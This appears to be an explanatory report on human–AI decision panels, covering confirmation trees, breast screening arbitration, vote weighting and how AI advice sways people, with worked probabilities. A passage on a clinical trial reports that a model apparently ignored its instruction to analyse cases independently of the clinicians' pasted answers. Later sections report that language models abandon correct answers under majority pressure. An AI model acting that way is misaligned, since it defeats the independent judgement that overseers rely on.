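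A list that starts with the largest disagreements is good for finding individual blunders but can miss a small, consistent bias. Suppose the AI overrates a writing style that a tenth of pupils use, and teachers agree with the scores in 70% of the comparisons that involve one of these pupils' scripts and in 83% of the others. If the pairs are random, 19% of comparisons involve such a script, so overall agreement is 80.5%, which is within the 80–85% that the company considers normal. In an assessment the size of the largest one, about 25,000 human judgements would involve the overrated style, more than enough to find the bias if someone analysed them separately.

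A single class provides much less evidence. No More Marking's *An AI marking case study* describes the class of 26 in the table, whose teacher made all the human judgements in under 20 minutes. Agreement of 62% means about 16 of the teacher's 26 choices matched the scores. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in six. The company attributes the low agreement to the pupils' similar ability, which makes close calls more common. The teacher was happy with the scores. Reliability was 0.88 out of 1, but this measures the consistency of all the judgements, 90% of which the AI made.

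The company has also compared schools that used AI judges with schools that did not. In a Year 3 assessment, both groups averaged 493, but scores varied less in the AI group, with a standard deviation of 39 compared with 46. The company is not sure why. Less random error in the judging would narrow the spread, but so would a failure to recognise very good or very weak writing. The schools chose whether to use AI, so their pupils may also have differed.

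### Evidence from outside the company

The closest independent evidence is a 2026 study by Alzarahni and colleagues, which used comparative judgement on 90 essays in Arabic. *Beyond the Black Box*, published by the rival provider RM Compare, summarises the results. The scores from GPT-4o's comparisons had a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.83 for experts and 0.79 for online workers. But GPT-4o's scores matched the experts' no more closely than the online workers' scores did (correlations of 0.67 and 0.68).

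Random error limits how closely two sets of scores can correlate, and the usual estimate of that limit is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The limit is 0.90 for GPT-4o and the experts, and 0.81 for the online workers and the experts. The online workers came closer to their limit than GPT-4o did, which suggests that GPT-4o was very consistent but judged something slightly different from the experts. But GPT-4o's scores explained 42% of the variation in marks that experts gave using a set of criteria, while the experts' own comparisons explained 29%.

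The *OpRaise Report*, from a Cambridge study of university essays, found that AI systems agreed more closely with each other than with human markers. They gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with complex sentences and a wider vocabulary. They also gave too many middling marks. According to the University of Cambridge, every AI system on average gave several points less to an essay that a person marked at 75, and several points more to one marked at 50. The systems marked essays one at a time, whereas a judge who picks the better of two essays can't give both a middling mark. But a preference for length could also affect comparisons, and if all the AI judges shared it, the scores would look more reliable.

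In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher analysed English essays from GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. They concluded that any advantage of human comparative judgement over ordinary marking could be explained by the number of judgements behind each score. Extra judgements cost little with AI, but 18 judgements by one model add less information than 18 by different teachers if the model repeats its mistakes.

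Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) states that using AI as the only marker for regulated qualifications in England would break the exam regulator's current rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. No More Marking's separate tool for mock exams gives people more authority than its writing assessments do. When the software has trouble reading an answer, the company lets the human mark override the AI's instead of combining the two.

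## A rule under which a person always approves the decision

The hybrid confirmation tree requires at least one person to choose the final answer in every case. A person and an AI first judge the case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) derived the rule's expected accuracy and tested it on existing human and AI judgements. It did better than a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, but worse than the AI alone.

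### How accurate the rule is

Suppose there are two possible answers, each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right with probability ha, and the decision is then correct. They disagree with probability h(1 − a) + a(1 − h), and the second person then has to be right. So

accuracy = ha + h[h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)]

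If the AI is as accurate as the people, a = h, and the formula becomes h² + 2h²(1 − h), the accuracy of a three-person majority vote. The tree is a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when the first person and the AI disagree.

Under this rule, one person always judges, and a second person judges only when the first person and the AI disagree. The table gives the results when each person is right 80% of the time.

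| AI accuracy | Accuracy of the tree | Average human judgements per case |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 1.26 |
| 95% | 94.4% | 1.23 |
| 99% | 95.7% | 1.21 |

A majority of three such people would be right 89.6% of the time. Even if the third person voted only to break ties, the panel would need an average of 2.32 human judgements per case. An AI as accurate as the people therefore saves one human judgement per case without reducing accuracy. In the last two rows, however, the tree is less accurate than its AI member alone.

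The order of the two people affects their workload but not the accuracy. Suppose a junior doctor is right 70% of the time, and a senior doctor and an AI are each right 90% of the time. The rule gives the right answer 93.6% of the time whichever doctor goes first. If the junior doctor goes first, the senior doctor has to look at only 34% of the cases.

### When the AI is better alone

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people reject it. That corrects an AI error with probability (1 − a)h² and introduces an error with probability a(1 − h)². The AI alone is more accurate when the second probability is larger, which happens when

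a > h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

The threshold is 69% for people who are right 60% of the time, 94.1% for those who are right 80% of the time, and 98.8% for those who are right 90% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time and each person is right 80% of the time, the two people correct the AI in 3.2% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 3.8%.

At the threshold, the AI's odds of being right, a/(1 − a), equal the square of a person's odds, so its log-odds weight is exactly twice a person's. An AI that is better than chance but below the threshold has less weight than the two people combined, so any two of the three members can outvote the third. Log-odds weights then give the same decisions as equal votes, and no other rule for combining the three answers would be more accurate. Above the threshold, log-odds weights would always give the AI's answer.

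*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If errors are independent, the weighted vote is more accurate than every one of its members unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. The paper also extends the weights to questions with more than two answers. With K options and equally likely wrong answers, a member who is right with probability p has a weight of ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). On a question with four options, an AI would have to be right 98% of the time to outweigh two people who are each right 80% of the time. The threshold is higher than on a two-option question because two people who are both wrong are less likely to choose the same wrong answer.

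### Results on six datasets

Berger and colleagues used published datasets of individual human judgements. For each case, they formed every possible ordered pair of people, put the AI's answer between them and recorded how often the tree was right.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a three-person majority (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
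| Skin cancer, images from other cameras | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Whether a defendant would be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the three-person majority, and it also beat majorities of 15 people. The only language model among the AIs was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the ForecastBench forecasts. The others were image classifiers and statistical models.

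The AI alone beat the tree even on the rearrest cases, where it was only slightly more accurate than the average person. If errors were independent, the tree should have been more accurate there. Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to correlated errors, which they model by having one member sometimes copy another's answer. Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time, and the second copies the first in half of all cases. Both are then right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 12%. When they agree, they are six times as likely to be right as wrong, compared with 16 times if they judge independently. The AI therefore does better alone once its accuracy exceeds 85.7%, rather than 94.1%.

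Correlated human errors also weaken a human majority. If the third person copies the first equally often, the three-person majority is right 82.4% of the time. Replacing one of them with an independent AI of the same accuracy raises this to 84.8%, and any AI more than 65% accurate would improve it. The AI's independence can therefore make up for lower accuracy. In five of the six datasets, people's judgements correlated more closely with each other's than with the AI's. The rearrest cases were the exception, by a small margin.

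Accuracy alone is also not enough to judge cancer detection. Only 20 of the 100 images in each skin cancer set showed melanoma, so someone who called every image harmless would be right 80% of the time. Berger and colleagues therefore varied how readily the AI gave a positive answer. A positive diagnosis needs a vote from only one of the two people if the AI always votes "melanoma", and from both if it never does. Settings in between let a clinic choose how many false alarms to accept for each cancer it catches.

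### How tiebreakers treat the AI's answer

More commonly, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

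The two arrangements differ in who resolves a disagreement between the first person and the AI. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, an independent tiebreaker chose the AI's answer 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's answer as advice switched to it only 34% of the time. In other settings, AI answers sway people more. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tree, which uses the tiebreaker, was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

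The 47% figure is evidence against treating human approval as a safeguard. Even after one person had caught the AI's mistake, the next person was slightly more likely to approve it than to reject it, so cases that mislead an AI evidently mislead many people too.

The result depends heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. On five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. With a tiebreaker from the best third, the tree did 5.6 to 17 points better than AI advice, depending on the first person's skill. With a tiebreaker from the worst third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice.

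The tree also did poorly at spotting fake hotel reviews compared with giving people AI advice and certain kinds of explanation. People working alone were right 51% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors are independent, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 69%, so requiring human approval would lose about half of the AI's advantage over people.

### A similar rule in breast screening

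In the NHS breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram, and others arbitrate when the two disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI system, using past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres. Pairs of human readers then arbitrated and, unlike the tiebreakers in the confirmation tree, could see what the AI had marked. One centre's procedure sent them only disagreements, while the other's sent them every case that either reader had flagged.

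After arbitration, the AI arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. The researchers estimate that it would cut reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, although arbitrations increased at both. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives a similar estimate of 32% less reading time, with 60% more arbitration readings.

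Human approval removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that doctors did not find until the next screening round, compared with 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8% and 5.5%. In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had rightly flagged. Some of these decisions are understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong part of the image in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. The arbitrators also overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 arbitrated cases in which it had flagged a woman without cancer.

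### Counting copies of one model as a single vote

The confirmation tree has only one AI vote, so panels that run the same model many times need another way to stop the copies from outvoting everyone else. Suppose three people, each right 75% of the time, sit on a panel with seven identical copies of a model that is right 85% of the time. Under simple majority, the copies win every disagreement by at least seven votes to three, so the panel is right 85% of the time and the people have no influence. The panel can count the seven copies as one vote. Zhao and colleagues instead gave each person seven times the weight.

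That leaves four votes, which can split 2–2. If a coin toss settles the ties, the panel is right 87.2% of the time. Log-odds weights do better. Each person's weight is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and the AI's is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. The AI and one person outweigh the other two people by 2.83 to 2.20, but three people who agree outweigh the AI by 3.30 to 1.73. The AI's answer therefore stands unless all three people reject it. If everyone's errors are independent, the panel's accuracy is

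0.85 × (1 − 0.25³) + 0.15 × 0.75³ = 0.90

The people overrule the AI in 7.7% of cases and are right in 83% of those.

The panel has to merge the copies before it applies the weights, because seven identical answers carry no more information than one. If each copy kept its own weight of 1.73, the seven copies would together have 12.1 points against the people's 3.3.

Errors in the accuracy estimates lead to errors in the weights, a problem that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) examines. Estimates from small samples can be far off. A model that gets all 20 test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, which would let it decide everything. In the example with three people, however, a rough estimate is enough. For any AI accuracy between 75% and 96.4%, the panel follows the AI unless all three people disagree with it.

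Copies of a model do not always give identical answers, but their votes still add little. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a test on legal documents in which Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of 30 questions the same way all 12 times. Across four models, taking a majority of three repeated answers changed accuracy by less than half a point in either direction. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains mathematically why the vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of repetitions grows. If that answer is wrong, more repetitions make a wrong result more likely. A panel could run a model several times and count its most common answer as one vote.

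It is harder to decide how many votes closely related models should get. In the product-listing study by Scarinci and colleagues, judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula for effective votes, two judges from the same family count as about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families as about 1.5. Merging all the models from one company into a single vote would therefore discard some information, but giving each a full vote would count some of it twice.

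### What guaranteed approval costs

If people are right 80% of the time, the confirmation tree could be at most 96% accurate even with a perfect AI, because both people would wrongly reject the AI's answer in 4% of cases. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, requiring human approval would add about 330 errors per 10,000 decisions.

Adding people can reduce this loss of accuracy. The panel with three people and one merged AI vote also guarantees that at least one person chose the final answer, since the three people can outvote the AI if they all reject its answer. If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time, this rule would be right 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the tree and 95% for the AI alone. If the panel asked people one at a time and stopped as soon as one agreed with the AI, it would need an average of 1.30 human judgements per case.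 These figures again assume independent errors. If the second and third people each copied the first person half the time, the three-person rule would be right only 91.4% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of people grows. With three people, the AI's choice can pass with the support of one person even if the other two oppose it, and with ten, it could pass even if the other nine opposed it.

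Some institutions will accept a loss of accuracy to keep a person responsible. *Confirmation trees*, the 2023 paper that introduced the rule, notes that people are reluctant to let algorithms decide for them and that the law may forbid it. The NHS has made a similar choice in a trial of AI-assisted breast screening that will include about 700,000 women. All clinical decisions will remain with NHS staff, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*.

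The case for human approval is different when people's own preferences define the right answer. No AI can then be more accurate than the people concerned, so the 94.1% threshold does not apply. But approval by one person does not ensure that the decision reflects what most people want. Suppose 60% of a population prefers option A, and two people are drawn at random for the confirmation tree. A wins 84% of the time if the AI votes for it, but only 36% of the time if the AI votes for B. Although a person approves every result, the AI's vote decides nearly half of them.

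## People who answer after seeing several AI opinions

In the hybrid confirmation tree, nobody sees the AI's answer before voting, so the AI can override a human view only by outvoting it. When people see AI answers first, those answers can also change how they vote. Humans still cast the same share of the votes, and the final count doesn't show who agreed with the AI all along and who switched to its answer.

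### One, three or five advisers

For *More Isn't Always Better*, Yuta Tsuchiya and Yukino Baba of the University of Tokyo recruited 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged one of three things from short profiles: whether Americans in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants gave an answer, read predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, then answered again.

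The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make a prediction from a series of questions about the profile. GPT-4o put the steps behind each prediction into plain language. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

Participants did better with three AI advisers than with one on two of the tasks. On the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the median participant scored 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority vote of three equally accurate advisers would be right 78% of the time, and a vote of five 84%. The advisers were all trained on the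 same 500 cases, so a vote among them would probably have gained less.

### Unanimous and split advice

Agreement among the AI advisers had a large effect on how often participants changed their answers, while the number of advisers had little effect. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with most of the advisers switched to the majority's answer.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
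|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

On reoffending and dating, participants switched answers significantly less often when one of five AIs disagreed with the others than when all five agreed. When three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, participants who had been right kept their own answer only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. With a 2–1 split, these figures were 60%, 75% and 65%. On reoffending and dating, participants switched to the answer of three unanimous AIs at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With five unanimous AIs, they switched less often when the answer was wrong (42% compared with 68% on reoffending,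 and 56% compared with 63% on dating).

Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random, so some of the difference between unanimous and split advice may come from the cases. The AIs probably agreed more often on clear-cut profiles, where a participant who disagreed with them may have been easier to persuade.

Near-even splits help explain why five advisers were no better than three. Accuracy rose on all three tasks after a 4–1 split, but did not rise significantly on any after a 3–2 split. After 3–2 splits, participants also became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks.

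Participants reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings of 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. These ratings did not differ significantly with the number of advisers. But on income, people with three advisers felt less in charge of their decisions than people with one or five. The researchers also tested whether participants switched more if they felt more pressure or thought the AI was more intelligent than they were. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In written comments, some participants described conformity, saying they felt they had to go along with the majority. Others said they had treated the AIs' answers as votes to count.

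In a second experiment, 88 new participants saw three AI advisers with names, face photographs and a conversational style. Accuracy and switching did not differ significantly from those with plain advisers. Participants found the human-like advisers more useful on the dating task and felt more in charge with them on the income task.

### How often good advisers disagree

A 3–2 split does not mean that anything has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a user would see a split, which they define as at least two advisers on each side. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, then

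chance of a split = 1 − q^(K−1) · (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) · (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms cover panels with at most one dissenter. For five advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives a 44% chance of a 3–2 split. If the five AIs in the experiment had been independent, nearly half the cases would have produced this split, which people found hardest to use.

Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a split more likely. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the user sees a split in about 61%. The advisers' accuracy, p, determines which probability approaches certainty faster. On a large panel, each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about 2√(pq), where q = 1 − p, and the chance of near-unanimity by about p. These factors are equal when p = 4/5. Below that accuracy, a split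 eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This first happens with six advisers at 60% accuracy and 14 at 70%. The majority keeps improving beyond that point, so adding advisers still helps a system that counts the votes itself, but the more frequent splits are a problem for a person who has to interpret them.

Agreement among AI advisers is reassuring only if they are independent. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, their unanimous answer is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K). For five advisers that are each right 70% of the time, this is 98.6%. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, advisers with correlated errors disagreed less often and were unanimously wrong more often, so a panel can look more trustworthy because its members share mistakes.

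### One adviser shared by three people

A shared adviser also makes the errors of the people who consult it depend on one another. Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, modelled a group whose members each rank the possible answers alone and then see one AI's ranking. Each person replaces their first choice with the AI's with probability π and otherwise keeps it. Only the people vote. If a person working alone is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, then

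chance that a person's final vote is right = πa + (1 − π)p

Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and all their original errors are independent.

| Chance of copying the AI | Each person is right | Majority is right | Majority is right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 25% | 81.3% | 89.6% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 87.9% | 35.2% |
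| 75% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 10.4% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0% |

If people copy the AI half the time, the majority becomes less accurate even though each person becomes more accurate. The majority does better when the AI is right (97.2%), but when the AI is wrong, several people tend to make the same mistake. The loss comes from sharing the same AI. If each person consulted a separate AI of the same accuracy, with independent errors, each would still be right 82.5% of the time, but the majority would be right 91.9% of the time.

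How much copying a large group can withstand depends on how strongly its members favour the right answer. If they choose it more often than any particular wrong answer by a margin of at least Δ, the condition in Karge and colleagues' model is

π < Δ / (1 + Δ)

Below this limit, the right answer still has the most expected votes even when the AI is wrong. For people who are right 64% of the time on yes-or-no questions, Δ is 0.28 and the limit is about 22%. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments with one AI adviser, participants who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer 27% to 51% of the time, depending on the task. At those rates, a large group would usually choose the AI's wrong answer.

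Karge and colleagues also derive a guaranteed minimum for the group's accuracy. In their example, 50 people choose among three answers with Δ = 0.3, and the AI is right only 20% of the time. If each person copies the AI 10% of the time, the guarantee falls from 79% to 16%. Actual accuracy would fall much less, from roughly 99% to 92% if the two wrong answers are equally popular. The guarantee also falls when the AI is always right, which the researchers attribute to the way they derived it. Their follow-up, *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, corrects this with a new formula. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and people who copy it 5% of the time, the guarantee rises from 79% to 83%.

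In experiments reported in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021), AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. In simulations based on those answers, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it. Personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

Sharing information can lead people to make the same errors even without AI. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

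AI help does not always make people's errors more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), one group had AI help with 15 cancer cases and then judged 15 more without it. On the later cases, its members were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% in a group that never had AI. Its committee decisions were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% in the other group. The assisted group also shared fewer errors. Its members had apparently learned from the AI, and they had no common advice to copy on the later cases.

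Letting everyone choose a different company's model would restore only some independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation comes from outcomes that would surprise any forecaster. The study found no clear sign that the models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, in the months after ChatGPT's launch, but it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

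### When changing one's answer is justified

People who switch to an AI's answer may be responding sensibly to evidence. Someone who is right 64% of the time and disagrees with an independent AI that is right 70% of the time should switch, because the AI's answer is then 57% likely to be correct. The group may still do worse when its members switch, as in the three-person example, even though each of them has good reason to do so.

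Counting the same evidence several times is a different matter. Suppose a person who is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) disagrees with three AIs that are each right 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3).

| How the three AIs' errors are related | Odds in favour of the AIs' answer | Chance it is right | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (7/3)³ / 4 = 3.18 | 76% | switch |
| Identical | (7/3) / 4 = 0.58 | 37% | keep own answer |

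A person who mistakes three identical advisers for independent ones will switch answers when they should not. The answers alone don't show whether the advisers are independent, so the system that presents them would have to disclose how often the advisers make the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

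The switching rates in *More Isn't Always Better* do not show whether participants made this mistake, but they suggest that people weigh panels imperfectly. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the margin matters, so a 3–2 majority is as informative as a single AI, and a 4–1 majority is as informative as three AIs that all agree. Yet on every task, people switched less for the larger, divided panel. Some of that caution may be sensible, because close splits are more common on hard cases, where each AI is less reliable.

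### Recording people's answers first

To keep human judgements independent, a panel can record people's answers before showing them any AI answers, then count those first answers and treat the AI's answer as a separate vote. Recording first answers is not enough if the panel counts later ones. All of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gave a first answer, and many still switched after seeing the AI answers.

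With log-odds weights, the AI's answer in the three-person example would stand unless all three people had chosen the other one. The panel would then be right 92.0% of the time, compared with 87.9% if people copied the AI half the time before voting. If the panel is meant to find out what people want, their first answers also show what they preferred before the AI influenced them.

The closest evidence on accuracy comes from Berger and colleagues, who found that the confirmation tree was more accurate than AI advice. However, the tree also adds a second person, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recording answers before seeing the AI's.

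*From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of whether clinicians should give their own answer before or after seeing the AI's opinion, and it found no advantage in asking them first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In both arms, the trial measured individual clinicians' final answers after they had seen the AI's opinion. It therefore did not test a panel that counts clinicians' first answers, and a panel can do worse even when its members individually do better.

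The clinicians in the trial also influenced the AI. When clinicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. To keep votes independent, a panel therefore has to hide the human answers from the AI as well.

Two other studies show that AI output can strongly affect people who have already made a judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved on average about halfway from their own first assessment to the AI's, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues asked 278 people to rate products from a description, and then again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, in either order. The summary had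 more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had changed their ratings more. People may therefore be poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them, which is another reason to keep their first answers.

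## One person discussing a question with language models

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, people read AI opinions but could not reply to them. In a discussion, people can reply and the AI members can change their answers, so each can influence the other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one person chatted with two language models. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% after the discussion, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

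### Deliberating after an AI debate

Carro and colleagues studied debate as a way to supervise AI. In this method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less about the subject decides which is right. The 507 human participants, recruited online, each saw a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical development. For example, one true statement was that the American government banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false alternative was that it paid for research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some then joined a discussion and chose a third time.

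In the mixed condition, one person deliberated with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told each model to argue for a different statement and did not tell participants who or what they were talking to. Each contribution could be up to 50 words. In the all-human condition, two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes, and a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part.

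| Who answered | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in mixed groups (105) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| People in all-human groups (127) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three people voting separately (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| The same groups, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

None of the changes in the first two rows was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The percentages imply that nine people in the mixed groups changed to the right answer during deliberation and six changed to the wrong one. Even before the correction, a significant result would have required at least 12 of these 15 people to change to the right answer. In the all-human groups, six people moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it. Average confidence nevertheless rose by about five points out of 100 in both conditions.

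Before the discussion began, when everyone had only read a debate, people in the mixed groups were already 8.7 points behind those in the all-human groups. They finished five points behind, so the AI members did not cause the gap.

### Separate votes by the same people

The gains in the last two rows were significant, but Carro and colleagues assembled the groups of three after the experiments. They drew on 216 participants from three of the experiments, grouped people who had read the same debate, and counted the answers they had given before any discussion. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence produced the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority.

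Much of the improvement came from reading the debate, and voting added to it. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individual accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. If three people vote independently at these accuracies, their majority is right 47.7% of the time before the rise and 62.8% after it, so voting turns a gain of 10 points into one of 15.

The voting rows give the accuracy of groups and the deliberation rows give the accuracy of individuals, so the table does not show that voting beats deliberation. A majority vote among people who had just deliberated might also have been right more than 62.2% of the time. It is safer to conclude that deliberation did not measurably improve the accuracy of people's earlier answers.

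### What two opposing models cannot test

Carro and colleagues set the two models against each other, so their design does not show how a person responds to an AI majority. It also puts the person in an unusually strong position. If the groups had decided by majority vote, the person would have had the deciding vote whenever the models disagreed, which they did after deliberation in 66% of groups. On a panel of three where the other two members vote by coin toss, a person has the deciding vote half the time.

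In the remaining third of groups, the two models gave the same answer despite instructions to argue for different statements. Some participants may therefore have faced a small AI majority, but Carro and colleagues do not report those groups separately.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how much a person can influence the models. The main outcome was human accuracy, but the researchers also recorded the models' answers. During deliberation, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 88.4% for the model whose instructions included a true belief about the general topic, and from 32.6% to 24.4% for the model with a false one. Each model read arguments from both the person and the other model, so either set of arguments could have caused these drops.

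### How a majority affects AI members

Panels made up only of models give clearer evidence of majority pressure. In one set of experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold one belief about the general topic and a third copy to hold the opposite belief. The copies read a debate, answered, and then deliberated for three rounds.

| | Minority members who switched | Majority members who switched |
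|---|---|---|
| Members could keep different answers | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Members had to agree | 53.8% | 5.1% |

A unanimity rule gives each member a veto, so one human could in principle block a verdict that eight AIs supported. No majority rule with equal votes allows this. But a veto protects a minority view only if its holder keeps using it, and more than half of these minority members gave way. Nobody has run the same test with a person in the minority, who might give way more or less often.

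Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy. The panels' majority answer after the debate was right 49.0% of the time, and their agreed answer was right 44.0% of the time. By design, half of the panels had a majority with a false belief, which keeps these figures near 50%. Three copies that voted separately after the debate were right 53.8% of the time, significantly more often than the panels that had to agree. Some of the loss may reflect deadlock, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and the number of panels with the right answer fell by 19 during deliberation.

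Deliberation worked better on diverse panels, which combined models from different companies and gave each member a different demographic description. On diverse panels of seven, it raised members' average accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of seven Claude copies, accuracy slipped from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. The direction of switching differed too:

| Panel of seven | Minority members who gave up a correct answer | Minority members who gave up a wrong answer |
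|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models and descriptions | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On the diverse panels, being outnumbered was more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. The models and the descriptions varied together, so it is unclear from the experiment which of them helped.

These results matter for a human panel member even though no human took part. A person who disagrees with most of a panel may start with one or two AI members who agree with them. If the AI members are all copies of one model, discussion is likely to shift some of those supporters towards the majority view before the final vote, whether or not the person is right.

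### Do models defer to a member labelled human?

A model might resist a majority of other AIs if a person disagreed with that majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) is the closest test of this. The researchers gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions and, for each model, kept only the questions it answered correctly alone. The model then saw each question again with seven scripted answers, labelled as coming from AI assistants or humans. The table shows how often the model abandoned its correct answer for the majority's wrong one.

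| The seven other answers | Model answers immediately | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, no labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Seven AIs wrong | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Six AIs wrong, one AI right | 16.9% | 6.7% |
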